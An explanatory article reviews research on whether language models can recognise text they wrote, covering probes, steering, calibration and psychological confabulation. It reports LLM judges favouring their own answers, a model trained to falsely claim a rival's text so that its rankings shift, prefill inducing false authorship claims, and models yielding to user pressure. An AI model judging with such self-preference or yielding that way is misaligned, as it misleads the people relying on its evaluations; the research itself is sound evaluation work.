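# Telling genuine self-recognition from confabulated authorship claims by a language model's internal activations

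## How a language model is asked whether it wrote a text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits what it reads into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and repeats. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text that it generated from text by other models or by people. Researchers usually test for it by showing the model a text and asking whether the model wrote it. A yes is called an authorship claim, and a no is called a denial. An authorship claim is genuine if it rests on features of the text that point to the model, and confabulated if no evidence about who wrote the text led to it, though the model sometimes gives such a claim a high probability. Genuine and confabulated claims look the same in the model's output, so researchers have begun to examine its internal activations, the numbers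 it computes on its way to an answer.

A language model has no record to check for whether it wrote a text in an earlier conversation. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. (Some products save notes on past conversations and paste them into new ones, but the model still receives those notes as text.) When shown a summary it wrote last week, the model can judge authorship only from the summary's words and what it learned in training about how it and others write.

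A language model receives its earlier turns in a conversation as part of the transcript, in the same kind of tokens as everything else, with a short header marking whose turn each one is. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that header by placing the same text in the model's turn, the user's turn or the system message (the standing instructions of a conversation) and asking the model who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text was in the model's turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Only seven of the 25 models tested could distinguish their own turns from the other parts of the transcript, and they did so even when they had not written the text. Writing text into the model's turn, a practice known as prefill, can therefore lead a model to claim authorship falsely even when it reads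 its transcript correctly.

### From a question to a probability

In individual presentation, the model sees one text and answers yes or no. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Know Thyself?* (2025), showed the model a text followed by the question "Did you generate this text?" In paired presentation, the model sees two responses to the same request, one its own and the other by another model or a person, and picks the one it wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), used both formats and derived a graded score from each.

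A graded score is possible because the model computes a probability for every candidate token before it outputs one. For the yes/no question, researchers keep two of these numbers and rescale them so that they add up to one:

confidence = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "No" has 0.10 and other tokens share the rest, the confidence is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. A program that always prints the more likely of the two answers would print "Yes" whether the confidence was 0.51, 0.75 or 0.99. In the paired format, the confidence is calculated the same way from the tokens for the two options. Models tend to favour one position, so Panickssery and colleagues asked each question twice with the texts swapped and averaged the two scores. After a swap, Llama 2 picked the other text 89% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

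Researchers who use models through commercial interfaces often see only the text of the reply. Bai and colleagues had each model write a reply and searched it for "yes". This gives the rate at which a model claims authorship across many texts, but no measure of confidence for any single text.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes its input in layers, of which Qwen3.8-27B has 64. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The residual stream is the running sum that connects the layers. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next token, including "Yes" and "No". Whatever makes the model claim a text as its own must therefore be present in the residual stream before the model answers.

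A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model wrote the text it is reading. They train it on some texts and test it on others. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers.

Steering means changing a model's activations and observing how its output changes. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct choose between its own news summaries and those of GPT-3.5. The researchers took the mean residual-stream activations from cases where the model chose fairly and subtracted the mean from cases where it wrongly favoured its own summary. They then added the resulting vector to the activations while the model judged new pairs. This overturned 97% of the unjustified choices. The vector did not isolate the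 bias, however, because it also overturned 87% or 93% of the choices in which the model had favoured its own summary with good reason, depending on whether the prompts labelled the summaries with their authors.

Li and colleagues made a narrower edit. They took text in the model's own turn and, along eight directions per layer, replaced its activations with the values the same text has in the user's turn. In all seven set-ups they edited, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less, while the same edit along eight random directions changed it by at most 0.15. This control matters because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

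A probe and the model's confidence each give every text a score, and AUROC measures how well those scores separate the model's own texts from foreign ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text by the model scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no", so a model that denies writing any of the texts can still have an AUROC well above 0.5.

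### How often the answers are right

The early results conflict. Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When shown its own summary alongside one by a person or one of the other two models, GPT-4 picked its own with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from human ones. Fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, so the summaries contained far more evidence of authorship than these models had used before fine-tuning.

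When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, its average confidence that it had written the summary was 0.039 for its own summaries, 0.013 for human ones and 0.195 for Llama 2's. It denied writing nearly all of them, and its confidence was highest for the weaker model's work. Llama 2's average confidence was between 0.715 and 0.730 whoever the author was. Panickssery and colleagues turned single-text scores into pair scores by dividing the score of the model's own text by the sum of the two scores. Under that rule, a pair with scores of 0.039 and 0.013 counts as recognition with confidence 0.75. The ordering may be informative, but it is not an authorship claim, since the model would have answered "no" both times.

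Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on identity checks for people. Models wrote "security questions", and each model then had to pick out its own answer from several. The researchers found no general or consistent self-recognition across ten models. The models seemed to pick whichever answer they rated best, and they largely agreed on which models gave the best answers.

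Bai and colleagues took up the disagreement by testing ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model contributed 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. For each model, nine in ten texts came from another model, so always answering "no" would score 90%. No model beat that at either length. The average score was 82.1% on the short texts (range 47.9% to 90.0%) and 72.3% on the long ones (range 11.4% to 90.0%).

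Accuracy on such a lopsided set doesn't show whether a model wrongly claims texts or wrongly denies them, so the rates of "yes" are more informative. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of the texts. Gemini mostly denied the short texts and mostly claimed the long ones. At the low end, a model that scored 11.4% must have claimed at least 87% of the texts by others. Some of the denials may reflect caution more than inability, since in one case GPT-5's written reasoning based the answer "no" on uncertainty.

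The 90% bar is harsh, though. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would plainly have some ability to recognize its own writing, but it would score 78%. The F1 scores are stronger evidence for the pessimistic reading. F1 combines the share of a model's claims that are true with the share of its own texts that it claims. This hypothetical model would have an F1 score of 35%, and none of the ten models reached 30%.

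Bai and colleagues also asked the models to pick the author from a list of all ten. The models did about as well as chance, and on the long texts 97.7% of their answers went to the GPT and Claude families. That finding is now out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a single text and no list. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They rarely named the right model. Opus 5.5 did so for 5.8% of all texts, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. A model that can tell a Claude text from a GPT text can still have no grounds for calling a text its own if another model from the same lab might have written it. Desai and colleagues didn't ask the models whether a text was their own, so how readily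 these newer models claim authorship remains open.

### Why the format changes the result

With single texts, the main trouble is a standing tendency to say yes or no. Balanced accuracy corrects for it by giving own and foreign texts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (P(yes | own text) + P(no | other's text))

Under balanced accuracy, a model that always answers "no" or always answers "yes" scores 50%. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports this measure for five commercial models on three sets of Python problems. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations. Raw accuracy on the same answers ranged from 38% to 67%, mostly because some models claim authorship more readily than others.

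Pairs remove this tendency, because the model has to claim exactly one text. But a model that cannot tell which text is its own must still choose, and it can base the choice on some other difference between the two. In the pairs of Barkhordar and Thapa, accuracy correlated with how often the model's own solution was the longer one (r = 0.93 over 14 match-ups). GPT-5 picked its own code over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right for 97.5% of the same pairs. DeepSeek-V3, whose code was the shortest, scored about 30% against every opponent. When the researchers removed comments, type hints and variable names and repeated twelve tests, accuracy was at chance in ten of them. A trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that the models were not using.

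Perceived quality influences a model's judgments about prose much as length influences its judgments about code. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models across formats and kinds of text. Models claimed text by weaker models less often than text by stronger ones, and the difference in public ratings between the judging model and its rival explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy. The study then used the fitted trend to estimate how well each model would do against an equally rated rival, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For single texts, these estimates already correct for a model's tendency to favor yes or no.

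| Model | Pair, quoted by the user | Single text, quoted by the user | Pair, as the model's own turns | Single text, as the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.722 | 0.615 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.530 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.568 | 0.529 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.784 | 0.514 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| Average of models tested | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.598 | 0.516 |

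Qwen 3.0 80B has the best score with quoted pairs but is close to chance on single texts. GPT-4.1 shows the reverse. St. Amand and colleagues attribute the general advantage of pairs to the model seeing twice as much text and being able to compare the two styles. Scores vary least in the last column, where every model is within 0.05 of chance. In that format, even a text the model didn't write carries the header of the model's own turn, so the header counts as evidence of authorship for every text.

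Much of the old disagreement therefore comes from different tests, and no single accuracy describes what all models can do. Some models do stand out on particular tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct can pick its own text from a pair, though less well when the two texts are equally long, and G. (2026) found in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claims its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. Results from single-text tests are weaker, and they are the relevant ones for a user who has one text and wants to know whether to believe the model's "yes".

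### What false claims do to a judge

Developers use language models as judges to grade or rank the output of other models, and the judge is often one of the models being compared. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues found that the better they trained a model to recognise its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and that the relationship was roughly linear.

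Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied harmful self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. Five models answered reading-comprehension questions with known solutions and then judged pairs of answers. Among pairs in which the judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognition and preference correlated at r = 0.63. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms lowered both. Having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own style should have removed the remaining cues, but recognition and preference both rose. Mahbub and Feng suggest that when the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. If so, agreement may also explain part of the 0.63 correlation, since a judge that still believes its wrong answer has a reason both to prefer it and to claim it.

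The size of the bias is also disputed. Some of a model's votes for its own answers are ordinary errors that a judge would make about anyone's work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared 37,448 evaluation pairs with a control group and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control baseline.

A language model's verdict on a text seems to depend on whether it identifies the text as its own, even when it is mistaken. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling texts "self" or "other" shifted the verdicts. Without labels, the judges' preference for their own text was no longer significant after controls for quality and for the judge's severity. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to falsely claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, then had it rank the output of several models on a standard set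 of 805 instructions. Qwen's text rose by 1.14 places on average. When they trained Qwen in the same way to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, that text rose by 0.33 places.

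## What separates a genuine authorship claim from a confabulated one

A model's claim to have written a text is true if the model generated the text and false otherwise, whatever led the model to make the claim. The cause may be phrasing that is common in the model's writing and rare elsewhere, or something unrelated to authorship, such as a tendency to answer "yes". Either kind of cause can produce true or false claims, so there are four combinations of cause and truth.

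| Cause of the claim | The model wrote the text | Someone else wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of authorship in the text | Genuine recognition: the model claims its own summary because of phrasing typical of its writing | Mistaken claim: the model claims a summary by a closely related model that uses the same phrasing |
| Something else | Lucky true claim: a model that says "yes" to everything sees its own summary | False confabulated claim: the same model sees a summary by a person |

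Both claims in the lower row are confabulated. The one that is true only by luck causes researchers the most trouble, because any test that counts correct answers scores it as a success. Llama 2's confidence that it had written a summary was about the same whoever the author was, so its true claims were probably lucky.

A feature is evidence that a model wrote a text if it is more common in that model's texts than in those of the other possible authors. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

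P(feature | this model wrote the text) / P(feature | someone else wrote the text)

Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of a model's summaries and 10% of everyone else's. If half the summaries in a test are the model's, finding the phrase in one raises the probability that the model wrote that summary from 50% to 75%. The size of the increase depends on who wrote the other summaries. A phrase that people rarely use may be just as common in the output of other chatbots, and in a test against them, finding it would leave the probability at 50%. An authorship claim based on that phrase can therefore be genuine in a test against human writers and confabulated in a test against other models.

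A model that claims a text only because it appears under the header of the model's own turn has not recognised anything in the text itself. The claim isn't confabulated either, because that header is reliable in ordinary use. The definitions are easiest to apply when a user quotes the text and no header shows who wrote it.

### Confabulation in people

In psychology, confabulation means giving a made-up account without intending to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain their own behaviour this way. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded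 that people answer such questions from general theories about which reasons are plausible. These theories are sometimes right, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the person observed what went on in their own mind.

Another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson shows how to look for reports that are correct only by luck. Students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later answer. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. By comparing students who had seen a cue with students who had not, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many answers each cue had influenced. They then compared this estimate with the number of students who reported an influence. For one of the eight answers, the number of reports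 was 244% of the estimate, so more than half of those reports must have been wrong if the estimate was accurate, and the correct ones could have come from the same guesswork.

A false clue can expose this kind of guesswork too. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. Many solved the problem soon after Maier casually set one cord swinging, but fewer than a third credited this hint. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

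*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical reading of the stocking study. It argues that introspection is properly about the process of deciding, which researchers have confused with its causes. On this view, a shopper could be well aware of choosing without knowing that the stockings' position had influenced the choice. The dispute matters less for authorship, because "I wrote this" is a statement about where a text came from, and its truth doesn't depend on how anyone describes their thinking.

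Confidence did not indicate accuracy in a later experiment. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, a failure that Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and real choices. After a swap, some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, while others cited features that only the original face had and so were still describing their real choice.

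Research on source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from, is closer to the question of authorship. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) discusses cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports that people misremember actions they watched as actions they performed, and actions they performed as actions they watched. These errors resemble a model's false claims and false denials of authorship.

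The usual explanation is that memories carry no label of their source, so people infer it. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a remembered news story with sounds but no pictures, which a person might attribute to the radio. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of one's own ideas tend to contain more traces of thinking and fewer sensory details. People also rely on plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they have no memory of reading it there.

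### What carries over to language models

A language model can infer whether it wrote a text from the text's features and from how plausible it is that it wrote it, much as people do. A person may also remember writing an essay, but a model has only the transcript of the current conversation.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested fifteen language models for choice blindness. Each model chose the better of two responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one and asked for its reasons. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. These rates are far lower than people's, but the models' original answers were still in the transcript. When the original answer gave only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly more likely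 to accept the false statement, while six still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the statement against the wording of their earlier reasoning, which tests reading more than self-knowledge.

A label can also change how a model treats an earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to its first answer when it can see that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model the answer came from another model. It then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant.

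Models can also invent reasons for words they did not choose. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. When "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!" When "scarf" appeared throughout one of its answers, Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. Across 19 models, fewer than 0.1% of the judged replies stated that a word had been substituted. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, so these invented excuses are not typical.

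Cetoli calls these replies "confabulated agency", but they contain two separate claims, one about who wrote the inserted words and one about why. The model had some basis for treating the words as its own, because they stood in its own turn, where words are normally the model's, but it had no basis for explaining them as a joke or a slip of the tongue. Similarly, a model's authorship claim may rest on good evidence even if its explanation for the claim is invented. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has cited brevity both when claiming one summary and when disowning another, though it had written neither.

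### Why a confident, correct claim is not enough

It is tempting to say that a model must have recognised its text if it claimed the text with high confidence and was right. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The model gave "yes" a high probability.
2. The model did write the text.
3. A model would not be so confident unless something in the text had led it to say "yes".
4. A model that was only guessing would not have been right.
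5. Whatever in the text led the model to say "yes" was evidence of authorship.

Researchers can determine the model's confidence from its output and the text's origin from their own records. The other premises are assumptions, any of which can be false.

Even if nothing in the text supports the claim, a model may give "yes" a high probability because of how the question is worded or because its training rewarded agreement. Wu found that pressure alone can change what models say about themselves. When a user correctly stated which response a model had preferred but pressed it to change its mind, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials.

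A guess can easily be right. Let π be the share of texts in a test that the model wrote, t the rate at which it claims those texts, and f the rate at which it claims everyone else's. The share of its claims that are true is then

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If the model claims all texts at the same rate, t equals f and the share of its claims that are true is π. A user who mostly pastes in a chatbot's own drafts might find that 90% of its claims are true, even if the chatbot claims every text. Counting only the confident claims doesn't help if the model is equally confident about texts by others.

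Even when a feature of the text leads a model to claim authorship, that feature may not be evidence of authorship. The model may claim a text because it is long or well written, or because the model agrees with its conclusion. The claim may come with high confidence, but the model would also claim any other author's text that had the same feature.

### Changing the author and little else

A better, counterfactual test is whether the model would have answered differently if someone else had written a text of the same length, on the same topic and in the same format. Researchers can't observe this directly for a single text, but they can approximate it by giving another author the same prompt, matching the two texts for length and layout, and asking the model about each separately. If the model claims to have written both, the author probably made no difference to its answer.

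Suppose a model claims 80 of 100 texts that it wrote and 60 of the 100 matched texts by another author, and that replacing its own text with the matched one sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no" but never the reverse. The model would then have made 60 of its 80 true claims anyway, and only 20 depended on the author. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to the word pairs. In both cases, it estimates how many claims depended on the factor being tested but doesn't identify which ones.

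The estimate can also undercount genuine claims. If the other author happens to use the model's typical phrasing, that phrasing may lead the model to claim both texts. Its claim to its own text would then be genuine, even though its answer was the same for both. Testing against several authors with different styles reduces this problem.

Matching texts for length excludes some real evidence. If a model writes longer answers than its rivals, length helps identify its texts, and a claim based on length could meet the definition of genuine recognition. But a model may favour long texts regardless of how long its own are. DeepSeek-V3, for example, usually chose its rivals' Python solutions over its own, which were shorter. To count a length-based claim as genuine, researchers would have to show that the model favours shorter texts when its own are shorter.

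### The same tokens give the same activations

Looking inside the model can reveal more than its answer, but there is a limit to what it can reveal about the past. At each layer and token, a language model computes its activations from its weights and the tokens it has read so far:

activations = F(weights, tokens)

A separate program picks each new token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the context. That token is the only record of the choice available to the model's next computation, so the model would have received the same input if a user or a researcher had inserted the token there.

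If the weights are fixed and nothing interferes with the computation, identical contexts produce identical activations, whether the model sampled the text or someone else inserted it. A probe that reads those activations must therefore give the same result in both cases, and the model's own confidence must also be the same. Rounding can vary slightly with how the hardware and software schedule the work, so the activations may not match to the last digit, but these differences don't reliably indicate who supplied the text.

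The conclusion holds only for identical contexts. If a researcher inserts words that the model was unlikely to choose, the activations can show that the words were unexpected. The conclusion also doesn't cover experiments that alter the activations directly. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to make a model accept an inserted word as intended.

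Activations can therefore help to answer the question "would I have written this?", but they bear on "did I write this?" only by inference. Bayes' rule shows what the inference needs:

odds that the model wrote the text = prior odds × P(text | this model) / P(text | other authors)

The prior odds depend on how often texts in this situation come from the model. The model can compute the text's probability under itself by multiplying the probabilities it gives to successive tokens. It also needs a rough estimate of the text's probability under other authors, which it could only have learned in training. A famous speech may be highly predictable for a model that has memorised it, but it is just as predictable for every other model that has memorised it, so its predictability is not evidence that this model produced it.

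Short texts usually provide little evidence of which model wrote them. If two models would both answer a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 90% of the time, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, and the answer doesn't help identify which of them gave it. Small differences add up in longer texts. If one model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the other model does, the ratio after 100 tokens is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131. Even a very high ratio can't show whether someone copied the text into the conversation. Finding that out requires a record kept outside the model, such as a server log.

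### Hard cases

Suppose a person and the model write the same sentence, word for word. In the same context, both copies produce the same activations and the same answer when the model is asked whether it wrote them. If it answers "yes" because the phrasing is typical of its own writing, the answer is genuine recognition for the model's copy and a mistaken claim for the person's. The activations can show what caused the claim, but whether it is true depends on who wrote that copy.

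A model's mistaken claims are more predictable when the text comes from a sister version, another model from the same lab with similar training. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could usually name the lab behind a text but rarely the exact model. If a model claims a text because of features that its whole family shares, those features are strong evidence that a human didn't write it but almost no evidence that a sister version didn't. A test that includes only human writers would not reveal this weakness.

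The same model can also write in very different styles. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write under eight personas and then read the results under each of them. The model's uncertainty about the next token, or entropy, was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, especially when both were the default assistant. A text that the model wrote as a pirate is still its own, so denying authorship would be an error. But under the assistant persona, the text looks less like something the model would write. Whether the model would have written a given text therefore depends on the prompt.

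At a high sampling temperature, a model writes text that it would be unlikely to write under normal settings. At temperature T, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the unlikely one has a 9% chance at a temperature of 2 and a 29% chance at 5. As the temperature keeps rising, all tokens become equally likely, and any two models with the same vocabulary produce the same kind of noise. The text then contains no evidence about which model wrote it, so a model that correctly claims authorship can only be right by luck.

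Asvin G. and Lindsey observed a milder version of this effect in the base model of Llama-3.1-70B, which has no chat training. The model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, fell as it wrote at low temperatures and rose as it wrote at a high temperature. A signal based on entropy would therefore make some of a model's own text look like someone else's.

### Knowing a style and telling two styles apart

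A person who finds an old, unsigned essay may recognise their own style without remembering writing it. Most people would call that self-recognition, and source-monitoring research suggests that ordinary memory also relies partly on inference from such features. On this view, self-recognition can only be recognition of one's own style, and it is unfair to ask more of a model.

Genuine recognition requires that features typical of the model lead to the claim and that the model connect that style with itself. It doesn't require any memory of writing the text. The ability to tell two styles apart is not enough. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could distinguish texts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from human texts at above-chance rates, although it had written neither set. The base version of Llama 3 8B picked up on a difference between its own texts and human ones, but it tended to attribute the longer text to the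 other author even though its own texts were longer.

Paired tests are particularly likely to blur this distinction. A model shown a human's summary next to a chatbot's may choose the chatbot's because it has learned that it is a chatbot. That choice relies on self-knowledge, but the model would claim another chatbot's summary in the same way. A model that has learned its own style should also recognize its writing when it is paired with text by new authors, including ones whose style differs from the model's in the opposite direction, and when it is shown alone.

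It is still unknown how models connect a text with themselves, when they do. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model may recognise its style or the character traits of its usual persona, or may compare the text with what it had intended to write, and they suspect a mixture. A model can compare a text with its earlier intentions only if at least the original request is in the context, so it would have to recognise a text quoted on its own by style or character.

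### Comparison with introspection

Lindsey faced a similar problem in studying introspection, since a model's reports about its internal states may also be made up. Lindsey sets four criteria for a report to demonstrate "introspective awareness". The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. The state must influence the report internally, so that the model can't just infer its state from its earlier output. The model must also represent itself as being in that state before or while it reports the state, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

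The accuracy and grounding of an introspective report closely resemble the truth and cause of an authorship claim. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model may give it only because of its training, without examining its own structure. A model trained to claim every text would likewise be right about the texts it wrote. However, a grounded introspective report must depend on a state inside the model, while a grounded authorship claim must depend on evidence about where the text came from.

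The internality criterion therefore excludes much of what counts as genuine recognition here. A model that identifies its style in a quoted text is drawing a conclusion from the words on the page, as a well-informed outsider could, so its claim can be genuine without being introspective. The claim comes closer to introspection if it also depends on an internal state, such as a signal of how well the model predicted each word.

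To explain the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love" while someone asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without representing its own state. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations. The same worry applies to steering experiments on authorship, because a change to the activations that makes a model say "yes, I wrote this" may promote only the word "yes". Researchers can check by asking the model whether someone else wrote the text. If the change affects what the model represents about authorship, the model should answer "no".

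## What a model's confidence shows about its claim

A confident claim is an authorship claim to which a model assigns a probability above a threshold that researchers set in advance, such as 0.95. How far researchers should trust such claims over hesitant ones depends on how they measure confidence, how readily the model answers "yes" regardless of the text, and how many of the texts it is given are its own.

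### Three measures of confidence

Answer probability comes directly from the model's output. In an authorship test it is the probability of "Yes", and for a longer answer it is usually an average over the tokens. Stated confidence is a rating the model writes on request, such as 8 out of 10. Agreement is the share of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer. Semantic entropy refines agreement by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups.

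For a one-word verdict, agreement between samples is only a noisy estimate of answer probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.99, eight samples will all be "Yes" 92% of the time. At 0.90 this falls to 43%, and at 0.75 to 10%. Agreement becomes more informative when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning can differ between samples. Answer probability becomes less useful, because once the model has concluded in writing that it wrote the text, "Yes" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

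Some models use confidence scales crudely, even though stated confidence looks like the most direct measure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small open models multi-step arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave ratings that collapsed to two values, with about the same error rate at each.

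A larger model did better in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and answer probability did so with 0.76. The two measures still contained different information. When the researchers later showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were correct, stated confidence predicted its verdicts on the wrong answers (0.74), but answer probability did not (0.48). Researchers who study confident authorship claims therefore need to say which measure they used, because each could select a different set of claims.

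### Calibration and a lean towards "yes"

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims it makes with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be true. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and add up the mismatches, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

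If a model makes 100 claims with a confidence of 0.95 and 75 of them are true, the mismatch in that bin is 0.20.

Chat training tends to make calibration worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their chat-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The chat-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. For Mistral-7B, 96% of the base model's answers at that level were right, against 75% of the chat-trained model's. The chat format explains only part of the change. In the three models also tested without it, the chat-trained versions still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base versions. Researchers usually ask chat-trained models about authorship, so they can't take a probability of 0.95 for "Yes" to mean a 95% chance that the claim is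 true.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model can recognise its own writing, either. If half the texts in a test are its own, a model that gives every text a confidence of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration also depends on the share of texts that are the model's own. A model that is calibrated when half the texts are its own will become overconfident when only a tenth are, unless the prompt reveals the change.

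A general lean towards "yes" or "no" is different from an inability to tell cases apart. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. It uses the rate of "yes" when "yes" is correct (H) and the rate of "yes" when it is wrong (F):

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

lean: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the cases apart, and a negative c means it leans towards "yes". When Gemma 3 27B checked its trivia answers, it endorsed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues report a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. The model could tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but its bias towards "yes" led it to endorse most of the wrong ones.

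That lean changed with the answers being judged. When the researchers substituted wrong answers that Gemma had not given, c moved to −0.78 for plausible answers and −0.14 for unrelated ones. A correction for lean estimated on one set of texts may therefore be wrong for another. The same problem arises in authorship tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly denied writing short texts and mostly claimed long ones.

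The experiments in *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* separate lean from sensitivity without asking the model to rate its confidence. A model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the researchers compared its choice with whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. Grok-3 passed on far too many questions, but its choices still tracked which ones it could answer on all four question sets. Across the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, the correlation between choosing to answer and having answered correctly in the earlier test was at most 0.32.

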